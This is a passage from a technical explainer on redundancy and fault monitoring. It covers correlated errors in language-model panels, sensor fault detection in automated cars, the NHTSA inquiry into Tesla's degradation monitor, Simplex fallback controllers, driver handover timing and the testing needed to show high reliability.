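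Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy tended to give similar answers, even when they came from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grouping is weaker evidence that models make similar mistakes, because the comparison also counts questions that both models answered correctly. Opus and Gemini were right so often that they had to agree on at least 77% of the questions, however different their mistakes were.

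For code, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite. Their similarity score is 0 when two programs fail together as often as chance would predict, and rises as more of their failures coincide. It averaged 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the least similar pair, and 2.40 for two weak models, Claude-3.0-Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. Stronger models seem to avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

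The average score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Part of this increase occurred because the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Ali compared models by which questions they got wrong, across a mix of easy and hard questions. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem by which tests they failed, after removing problems that most programs solved or most failed to solve. This may have removed many of the cases where strong models would fail together. Their twelve models also included several small or older ones, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

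Knowing which company made each model also does not reliably predict whether the models will make the same errors. On the medical statements, errors were clearly more correlated within model families than between them, but on Colombian law, accuracy predicted similar answers better than the company did. A builder therefore has to measure how often the candidate models are wrong together on the kind of question the system will answer.

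### Accuracy gap, shared errors and type of task

The table compares five of the pools, each with its own best member. For the medical statements, the single model's figure comes from one run, while the pool's is an average over all runs.

| Pool | Pool's accuracy | Best member alone | Answers per question, pool and best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% | 15 and 1 |
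| Gemma and Qwen, SuperGPQA, equal vote | 70.8% | 69.0% | 48 and 24 |
| Gemma and Qwen, forensics, 40% of the vote to Gemma | 30.6% | 31.1% | 48 and 24 |
| R1-8B with Qwen3-30B as helper, mathematics, 5 of 8 | 83.6% | 84.0% | 24 and 8 |
| Five models selected by information, medicine | 83.7% | 83.1% | 5 and 1 |

Every pool used at least twice as many answers as its best member, so none of these results shows a pool outperforming its best member with the same number of answers. The two pools that outperformed their best members did so by less than two points.

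The accuracy gap between models explains much of the pattern. The Colombian panel gave equal votes to models up to 33 points apart, and its accuracy fell sharply. Combining Gemma and Qwen improved accuracy when they were about one point apart and reduced it when they were almost nine points apart. But a small gap does not guarantee a gain. On GPQA Diamond, the two best models were two points apart, and giving the second any weight made the result worse, perhaps because it could correct too few of the first model's errors or because 198 questions are too few to detect a small gain.

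The type of task affects how harmful shared errors are. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so models that are wrong can easily agree on one. In open mathematics problems, wrong answers can vary more. The system can also run a program, which can reveal an error that more reasoning by the same model would repeat. For free-text answers, the system must also recognise when different wordings mean the same thing. In the forensic test, Ali grouped all the correct answers together using the answer key, which a system in use would not have.

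Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The code studies report gains over the average program, while the law and mathematics studies compare the pool with the best model. The average is the relevant baseline for a builder who cannot tell which model is best. A builder with a few hundred labelled questions can usually identify a clearly better model, and the pool then has to outperform that model. The ranking may still change when the questions change or a provider updates a model.

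## Detecting that a component has become weaker during operation

A component's error rate can change quickly, for example when a provider updates a language model or low sun blinds a camera. The weights and thresholds that a builder set from earlier tests may then no longer fit. A run-time monitor usually has to detect the change without access to the correct answers, so it measures something that tends to change when a component gets worse, such as the brightness of an image or the gap between two sensors' readings. Any such monitor misses faults that don't affect what it measures.

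### Kinds of sensor fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by root cause. It counts anything that corrupts a sensor's output as a fault, including fog, which is not strictly a fault under the car-safety standard ISO 26262. The examples in the table come from this taxonomy, except the one for synergistic faults. The last column adds a check that might reveal each kind.

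| Category | Examples | Check that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead camera pixels, an ageing lidar laser, a radar amplifier that loses gain | Comparison with the sensor's signal when new |
| Environmental | Glare, mud on the lidar window, radar echoes that create ghost objects | Signal checks for glare and mud, other sensors for ghosts |
| Calibration | Alignment that drifts with vibration or heat | Comparison of positions between sensors |
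| Software | Buffer overflows or errors in the sensor's own image processing | Checks for late, repeated or garbled frames |
| Synergistic | A thin film of dirt that scatters light from a low sun | Several checks together |

The film of dirt shows why interacting faults need their own category. The dirt does little harm in the shade, and the car might cope with the sun if the dirt weren't there, but dirt and glare together can blur most of the image, even though neither alone would trigger an alarm.

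A lidar laser can fail suddenly or lose power over months. A monitor that compares today's signal with last week's would miss the slow decline, because last week's signal will have weakened almost as much.

Systems that use fusion still need monitors. Possenti and colleagues point out that a robust fusion method can mask a weak sensor without identifying it, just as a vote can hide a weakened member.

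### Checks on one sensor's signal

The simplest monitor examines a sensor's data before any model interprets it. If part of a car's camera image stays the same while the car moves, something is probably stuck to the lens. If a large area of the image is at maximum brightness, glare has hidden whatever was there.

A system can check its lidar by counting the points that return from the stretch of road just ahead. If a clean sensor normally gets 2,000 points from that stretch in each sweep, a fall to 1,000 suggests mud, fog or a weak laser. A count for the whole scene would be less useful, because an open field returns few points even when the lidar works properly. A wet road can also lower the count, because it sends less light back.

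Checks on signal quality are fast and often point to a cause, but they don't measure whether the model can still find a pedestrian in the image. A builder has to choose their thresholds from labelled tests, for example by measuring how the detector's miss rate rises as glare covers more of the image. The checks also can't detect unfamiliar objects, so a sharp, well-lit picture of a vehicle that the network never learned to recognize will pass all of them.

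### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

A model's confidence may fall when its input gets worse, so a monitor can track average confidence over the last few seconds. A builder can also train several copies of a network from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Both methods fail when the model is confident but wrong, and copies trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

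Detectors have a further problem, because they assign a confidence only to the objects they report. If fog hides every distant pedestrian but the detector still finds the ones close to the car, its average confidence may even rise, because the average no longer includes the difficult cases.

Another approach tests whether the input resembles the training data. In a simple version, the builder records the mean and standard deviation of several features across the training images. For each new image, the monitor divides each feature's distance from its mean by its standard deviation, then adds up the squares of the results.

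Suppose brightness has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the training images, and contrast has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A foggy image with a brightness of 130 and a contrast of 20 is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in brightness and 3 in contrast, so its score is 1.5² + 3², or 11.25. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary images score above 9.2, so a monitor that uses 9.2 as its threshold would flag this image. Real systems usually apply the same idea to the features inside a network.

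A model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. A strange advertisement on a bus may trigger the alarm even though the detector finds every pedestrian around it. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. If the camera freezes on an image of a street that the car has already left, the alarm may not go off because the image looks familiar.

For a language model, a builder can measure accuracy more directly by mixing questions with known answers into the normal traffic. If a model answers 200 of these questions a day and is normally right on 90% of them, its daily score will usually stay within about 2 points of 90%. A fall to 80% would be obvious within a day, but a fall to 88% would take about ten days to distinguish from chance. The test questions also have to resemble those that users ask.

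A car can use a map to detect that a sensor has become weaker. If the map shows 50 traffic signs along a route, the system can count how many of them each sensor found. This gives each sensor's miss rate for signs, though not for pedestrians, and the map has to be current.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check tests whether an output is physically possible or consistent with other information. In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) designed such checks for roadside sensors that send lists of objects to automated cars. In trials on German roads, typical problems included sensors that reported wrong angles or produced more misses or false alarms than expected. Poor calibration or the air blast from passing vehicles could misalign a sensor, and dirt on its surface could cause misses.

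Three kinds of check can help detect that a component has become weaker during operation. Single-sensor checks test a report against fixed limits or against other details in the same report. Redundancy checks compare reports of one object from different sensors. Model-based checks compare the fused result with rules about how objects behave. For example, two solid vehicles cannot overlap, and a car cannot follow a bend of 20-metre radius at 30 metres per second, because that would require a sideways acceleration of 45 metres per second squared, more than four times gravity.

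A redundancy check has to distinguish a sensor that contradicts a report from one that was unable to confirm it. Geissler and colleagues therefore divide the belief about an object into three parts, which add up to 1:

exists = s × q

does not exist = s × (1 − q)

unknown = 1 − s

The factor *s* measures how well the sensor could judge whether the object exists. It combines general trust in the sensor with whether the object is in its field of view and whether something blocks that view. The factor *q* measures how plausible the sensor's report is in other respects. If *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, the system assigns 72% to "exists", 18% to "does not exist" and 10% to "unknown". If a truck hides part of the object and halves *s*, these become 36%, 9% and 55%. The lost belief should move to "unknown", as it does here, because a blocked view is not evidence that the object does not exist.

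In simulations, Geissler and colleagues injected three faults and found that each left a characteristic pattern in these measures. The main limitation they describe is that duplicating components can reveal more faults but requires more resources, while plausibility rules require few resources but cover only known relationships.

Checking a detector's output over time can also reveal errors. If a pedestrian in plain view disappears from the detector's list for half a second and then returns, the detector probably missed her. This check can't catch a pedestrian who is never listed, because it relies on gaps between detections.

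### Comparing the readings of two sensors

A consistency test measures whether two sensors differ by more than their known errors can explain. Suppose sensors A and B measure the same distance with independent errors, and the system believes that each has a variance of 1. Variances of independent errors add up, so the difference between the readings should have a variance of 2. The monitor calculates

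(reading A − reading B)² / 2

For healthy sensors, this *normalised squared difference* averages 1. If B's true variance is 9, the difference has a variance of 10 and the average rises to 5.

One reading is not enough to tell these situations apart. The table shows what happens when the monitor averages several results and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Each threshold is set so that healthy sensors exceed it 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next.

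| Readings averaged | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting the weak sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.63 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.02 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.88 | 99.5% |

At ten readings a second, the test in the last row takes two seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. If the errors persist from one reading to the next, as they often do in fog, the test takes longer.

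The monitor should also average the differences without squaring them. If B always reads 2 metres too far, the normalised squared difference averages 3, which a short test might miss. But over 20 readings from healthy sensors, the plain average is typically within about 0.3 metres of zero, so an average of 2 metres is unmistakable.

Neither average shows which sensor is at fault. A normalised squared difference of 5 is what the test would give if A had a variance of 1 and B had 9, but also if A had 9 and B had 1, or if both had 5. A third sensor, C, with a variance of 1 resolves this. When B is the weak one, the pairs A–B and B–C both average 5, while A–C averages 1. The system can even calculate B's variance by adding the variances of the two differences that involve B, subtracting that of the third, and halving the result:

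(10 + 10 − 2)/2 = 9

Finding a weakened component by comparing it with others relies on independent errors, as does estimating error rates from agreement. On the A320 that crashed near Perpignan, comparing the three angle-of-attack sensors would have flagged the working one as faulty, because the two frozen ones agreed. A model-based check did produce a message about the aircraft's weight, but the crew missed it.

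Unusually close agreement between two sensors can also be a sign of a problem. For healthy sensors, the average of 20 normalised squared differences falls below 0.41 only 1% of the time. A much lower value suggests that the sensors share data, both have stopped responding, or the assumed variances are too high.

When two sensors disagree, outside knowledge can replace a third sensor in identifying the faulty one. If the headlights are on and fog has reduced the contrast in the image, the camera is more likely to be at fault than the radar. Possenti and colleagues cite a diagnosis method that treats radar as a fault-free reference for finding faults in camera and lidar data. This works only if the radar has no faults, and their taxonomy lists several that it can have.

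### What disagreement can't show

Disagreement can also serve as an alarm for yes-or-no answers. If two classifiers each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, on

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of cases. If one slips to an error rate of 30%, they disagree on

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%

The healthy pair would disagree on about 18 of 100 cases, give or take 4, and the weakened pair on about 34, give or take 5. So 100 cases are usually enough to detect the change, though again not to identify the weaker classifier.

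An alarm based on disagreement between two classifiers fails when the same cause affects both. Suppose fog makes both classifiers wrong on the same 20% of cases and leaves their performance on the rest unchanged. Each error rate rises from 10% to 28%. But the classifiers always agree on the foggy cases, so disagreement falls from 18% to 14.4%. A monitor that tracked only disagreement would indicate an improvement, even though the error rates had almost tripled.

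For object detectors, the comparison also leaves out every object that both miss, as in the nuScenes test.

Calibration drift can go undetected because it can change where a sensor places an object without changing whether the sensor detects it. If a camera turns by one degree on its mount, its image stays sharp, its model's confidence stays high, and it still detects the same pedestrian as the lidar. Both sensors pass their own checks, so only a comparison of the positions they report can reveal the drift. A monitor can look for a displacement in one direction that grows with distance, which ordinary noise in the camera's position estimates would not produce. If the camera and the lidar share a bracket and the bracket turns, their positions still match, and the car needs a map or its own measured motion to find the error.

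### Learned fault detectors

A builder can train a network to recognise faults from labelled examples instead of writing rules. The gates in UP-Fuse and RAF do part of this inside a fusion network. A separate fault detector can also identify the faulty sensor and the type of fault, which matters for choosing the car's next action.

According to Possenti and colleagues, most diagnostic models learn from data that is heavily biased towards bad weather and contains few hardware or software faults. They have therefore released software that adds simulated faults to recorded data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each fault has four levels of severity. The software can insert faults as bursts of consecutive frames, and it labels every frame with the fault's category and severity and the part of the sensor affected. Testers can use these labels to measure how many faults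 a monitor detects and how many frames it needs to detect them.

Possenti and colleagues illustrate the routines with altered camera images, lidar points and radar scans from the Boreas driving dataset. These examples show what the faults look like, but not how well a detector trained on them would work on a car. A network may learn to recognize a simulated cracked lens and still miss a real one, so a builder should leave some kinds of fault out of training and test the detector on those.

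### The monitor's own errors

A monitor, like any detector, misses some faults and raises some false alarms. When faults are rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose a camera is seriously impaired for one second in every 1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the impaired seconds and 1% of the healthy ones. The table covers 100,000 seconds of driving, or about 28 hours.

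| | Seconds with an alarm | Seconds without |
|---|---|---|
| Camera impaired | 95 | 5 |
| Camera healthy | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 (9%) of the 1,094 alarms are correct. A driver who heard one every minute or two would soon ignore them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to less than 0.1%.

Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If the monitor's errors were independent from second to second, this rule would leave about 10 false alarms and still catch 90 of the 100 impaired seconds. In practice, a shiny road that causes an error in one second will probably cause another in the next, so the gain would be smaller. Information about the conditions can help more. If the car has already detected fog, in which the camera might be impaired for one second in ten, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

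Each extra confirmation also takes time. Suppose a monitor needs 2 seconds to detect that glare has blinded the camera, and the driver needs another 1.5 seconds to react. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 105 metres before the driver touches the brake. If a stopped truck was 100 metres away when the glare began, the car hits it at full speed. A tester who counted every alarm before the impact as a success would give this monitor a perfect score. The tester therefore has to set a deadline and count any later alarm as a miss.

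### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

Late warnings are central to the US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened its first investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars. NHTSA's opening filing, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the alleged defect as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

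On 18 March 2026, the agency closed that investigation and opened a more detailed one, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including those from the 2025 and 2026 model years. The new filing, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), narrows the alleged defect to a failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

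Tesla introduced this monitor in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the alleged defect, including two with injuries and one that killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the fatal crash to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

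In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, also with missing or late alerts. In each of these, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This combination is especially dangerous because the driver sees neither a timely warning nor any sign of braking. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

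Tesla told NHTSA that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

In the document that closed the first investigation, NHTSA also notes Tesla's April 2025 claim that it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. If true, this would reduce the need for a glare warning, but it would not by itself help with fog or dust.

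Crash reports alone can't show how often the monitor works, and there may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these limitations may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the missing measurements. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, requests the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, and their alarm thresholds. It also asks for the time between the first appearance of an obscured view, its detection, the alert and the system's disengagement. Monthly mileage for each driving mode would help relate the crashes to FSD use.

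Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Making the alert less noticeable reduces the annoyance of false alarms but also makes drivers more likely to overlook a real one.

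In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents there, and the document's title is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Another request covers public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. Drivers who believed such a claim would have had even less reason to watch for those limits.

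NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. The investigation appears to be still open. A timeline of regulatory action in Digital Trends (2026), written after a separate Tesla crash on 13 October, lists neither a recall nor a closure since the March upgrade. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, an engineering analysis such as EA26002 is required before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA has said that the available data raise concerns, but it has not found that the monitor is defective.

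## Responding when a component is found or suspected to be weak

A monitor's alarm prevents a crash only if the system or the driver can still do something useful. Because the alarm may be false, a suspicion justifies only a response that causes little disruption and that the system can undo. The table lists a car's main options, from least to most disruptive.

| Response | What the remaining components must be able to do |
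|---|---|
| Lower the component's weight | Outweigh its errors |
| Exclude it | Do its task without it |
| Switch to another channel | Drive on that channel's output alone |
| Restrict operation | Handle lower speeds or easier conditions |
| Hand over to a person | Keep driving until the person takes control |
| Stop safely | Find a safe place and reach it |

Lowering a sensor's weight works well when the sensor has become noisier, because its readings still contain some information. It is riskier when the errors could be any size. A sensor with a tenth of the total weight that reads 40 metres too far still shifts the estimate by 4 metres. Excluding the sensor removes this error, but a fusion network must then work well without that input.

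Excluding a component can also require a new voting rule. In the earlier example of three braking channels with 1% miss rates, the two-out-of-three vote missed 2% of obstacles once one channel had gone blind undetected. If a monitor detects the blind channel, the system can exclude it and brake when either of the other two detects an obstacle. If those two fail independently, the pair misses only 0.01% of obstacles, but it raises more false alarms.

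Switching to another channel works only if that channel is already running and has an answer ready, as the fallback does in Mobileye's arrangement.

### How strong a fallback must be, and for how long

A fallback's risk depends on how long the car uses it. Suppose a car meets a hazard every ten minutes on average. The full system misses 1 hazard in 10,000, and the fallback misses 1 in 100. If pulling over takes 30 seconds, the chance of missing a hazard on the way is about 1 in 2,000, slightly less than in an hour of driving on the full system. Continuing on the fallback for an hour would raise that chance to about 1 in 17. The fallback may therefore be acceptable for pulling over but not for finishing the journey.

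Driving more slowly reduces what the fallback has to do. A car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 128 metres to stop from 108 km/h, but only 60 metres from 72 km/h. If the remaining sensors reliably detect obstacles only up to 60 metres away, 72 km/h is the highest speed at which the car can stop in time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the same principle to systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input, requiring the system's maximum speed to depend on what its sensors can detect in the current conditions.

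The Waymo car that returned to its depot with a branch stuck to it operated in a degraded mode for longer than an emergency stop would have taken. According to Electrek, Dolgov also said that a single leaf on a sensor can bring a robot to a complete halt. Pulling over would have required only a clear space and a safe path to it, but to reach the depot the car had to handle every junction and pedestrian on the way with its remaining sensors. It could probably do this because the branch blocked only part of its view, whereas the fog that made another Waymo pull over in San Francisco surrounded the whole car. One successful return shows that the mode can work, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

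### The danger of switching back and forth

Suppose two sensors place the vehicle ahead at 50 and 52 metres, and the system always uses the one with the higher confidence score. If it switches from the second sensor to the first within a tenth of a second, the vehicle appears to jump 2 metres closer, which implies a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The car may then brake hard even though the gap has not changed.

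Seshan (2020), a school student, observed a similar problem in tests of Horus, a system that steers a model car using several cameras. The car was about one-thirtieth of full size and followed a black line around a track at the equivalent of 25 km/h. One camera was on the car, and two fixed cameras covered the track. For each camera, software calculated a steering command and a confidence, which depended on how much of the line the camera could see. Seshan simulated failures by switching off each camera at random for 0.4 seconds at a time.

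With only the on-board camera, the car could no longer follow the track when outages reached 30% of the intervals. With only the two fixed cameras, it could follow the track with outages of up to 35%. With all three cameras, the result depended on how the system combined their commands. When the system followed only the most confident camera, the car swung from side to side and drove poorly even when outages were rare. A plain average stopped the switching between cameras, but the car steered inaccurately because cameras with a poor view counted as much as the others. An average weighted by confidence worked best and kept the car on the track with outages of up to 40%.

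The experiment used one toy car on one track, so the percentages don't apply to real vehicles. It also tested only outright failures. When a camera was switched off, it reported an error, so the system detected the outage. A camera that tracked the wrong line with high confidence would still have skewed the weighted average.

Averaging also fails when the choice is between distinct actions. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average path leads straight into it. The system has to choose one plan and keep to it. It can switch only when a new source is clearly better, or keep each choice for a minimum time. When it switches between two estimates of the same distance, it can also blend from one to the other over a second or so.

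These delays are a drawback if the current source has failed. A common compromise is to exclude a component quickly and readmit it slowly. The camera monitor in the earlier example misses 5% of impaired seconds, so a system that used the camera whenever there was no alarm would readmit an impaired camera for about 5 seconds in every 100. Requiring ten seconds in a row without an alarm would almost eliminate these readmissions if the monitor's errors were independent. However, the monitor's 1% false alarm rate would then exclude a healthy camera about 10% of the time, because each false alarm would shut it out for at least ten seconds.

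UN Regulation No. 157 is much stricter about reactivation. If the system has stopped the car because the driver did not respond or a severe failure occurred, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

### A simple controller that takes over from a learned one

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have tested thoroughly or proved safe. A monitor lets the complex controller operate until the situation becomes dangerous, then switches to the simple one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

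The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it does not have to match the network's abilities. Engineers can therefore focus on checking the simple controller and the switching rule instead of trying to prove that the network never makes a mistake.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose it can only brake, slowing the car by 4 metres per second every second. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop, plus 15 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 3 metres between checks. The monitor should switch when a stationary obstacle is 130.5 metres away. If the switch happened at 100 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at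 about 53 km/h. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this kind of margin as a common technique. Engineers calculate the states from which the simple controller can recover, then shrink that set by the furthest the system can move in one time step.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a pole balanced upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network normally kept the pole up, and a standard linear controller was the backup. The monitor calculated an instability score from the angles and speeds of the arm and pole. The score was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could recover. The backup took over when the score reached 1 and gave control back only after the score fell below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevented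 rapid switching.

After a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored balance, and the network then resumed control. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

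Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the original method keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their version adds rules for returning control to the network and retrains the network after it has proposed an unsafe action.

The backup can also be complex if the system checks its plans as it runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace advance proof of the backup's safety. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how a system can always have a fallback by storing the latest trajectory it has calculated to be safe and reverting to it when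 necessary.

All these methods depend on accurate information about the system's state. Sensors on the pendulum measured its angles directly, but a car has to detect an obstacle before it can measure the distance to it. If a camera misses a stopped truck and the monitor relies on the camera's object list, the monitor will not switch. In a second test, Nesti and colleagues used a small rover. Its lidar data went to the protected part of the computer, which also ran the monitor, while its camera data went only to the network. This kept camera errors out of the monitor's data, but a lidar error could mislead both the network and the monitor.

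### Handing over to a driver

A handover takes time for detection, the alert, the driver's reaction and the manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review research on the driver's part and define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis they cite, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across studies, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers also take much longer than the average, so a system designed for the average driver would give slower drivers too little time.

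The table shows a handover at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). It assumes that the monitor takes 2 seconds to detect the fault, the alert starts half a second later, and the car then brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The slow driver's 8 seconds is an invented figure.

| Stage | Average driver | Slow driver | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 s, 60 m | 2 s, 60 m | 2 s, 60 m |
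| Start of the alert | 0.5 s, 15 m | 0.5 s, 15 m | 0.5 s, 15 m |
| Wait for the driver | 2.7 s, 81 m | 8 s, 240 m | 10 s, 300 m |
| Braking | 7.5 s, 113 m | 7.5 s, 113 m | 7.5 s, 113 m |
| Total | 12.7 s, 269 m | 18 s, 428 m | 20 s, 488 m |

The last column uses the limits in UN Regulation No. 157. The system must signal the driver to take over as soon as it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements, and it must intensify the signal within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system starts an automatic stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the signal began. It should normally slow the car at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

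Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time, but the period starts only when the system requests a takeover, so it does not cover the detection delay. A warning that comes just before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, leaves the driver almost no time to react.

If a truck is stopped 200 metres ahead when the fault begins, even the average driver in the table cannot stop in time, so the remaining components have to detect the truck. If the driver never responds, those components have to control the car for all 20 seconds. The regulation allows an immediate stop after a severe failure, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. So in practice, a car has to be able to keep driving for at least ten seconds after losing one sensor.

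The system may slow down while it waits. In the last column, slowing to 20 metres per second over the first five seconds after the alert would shorten the total distance from 488 to 350 metres. Liang and colleagues report that takeovers can get worse when drivers are given more time than they need, and that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

The automatic stop also depends on the sensors. A car approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stop to reach a safer place, so it still needs to detect traffic beside and behind it.

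A car without a driver cannot hand over control. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A proposed amendment from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and again uses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

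### When a language model in a panel weakens

A panel of language models usually has more time. It can withhold an answer or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. The main constraint is often how many questions that model or person can handle.

Suppose a panel of three models answers yes-or-no questions. Each model is wrong on 10% of them, and their errors are independent. The panel answers only when all three models agree and refers the other questions to a person. The table shows what happens if one model's error rate rises to 40%.

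| Panel | Questions referred | Wrong answers given without referral |
|---|---|---|
| Three healthy models | 27% | 0.1% |
| One weakened model, still included | 51% | 0.4% |
| Two healthy models, weakened one excluded | 18% | 1% |

Keeping the weakened model almost doubles the number of referrals. Excluding it cuts referrals below the original level, but more wrong answers go out unchecked, because two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer than three are. If wrong answers do a lot of harm and enough people are available to handle the referrals, keeping the weakened model until a replacement is ready may be better. Shared errors would raise the figures in the last column for every panel, because a question isn't referred to a person or a stronger model when all the models give the same wrong answer.

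## Showing that the whole system is reliable enough

An assessor can easily show that a panel of models is wrong on 1 question in 100, because 10,000 questions produce about 100 errors to count. The failures that matter most in a car or an aircraft are far rarer. Flight-critical functions in airliners, for example, may fail at most about once in a billion hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10 million hours. If there are 100 ways a catastrophic failure could start, and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each has to be rarer than about once in a billion hours.

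### How much testing the whole system would need

If a system fails on each case with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *N* cases without a failure is (1 − p)^N. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough cases that a system with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. This gives

N = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million. For 99% confidence, these numbers rise to about 46,000 and 460 million.

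A system that is only slightly better than required will probably fail this test. One with half the permitted failure rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. If a failure occurs, the tester can't simply keep testing until the results improve. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that extending a test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4.7/p cases.

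The test cases also have to resemble those the system will handle in use, and the result applies only to the version tested. Weast points out that a software update would restart the count.

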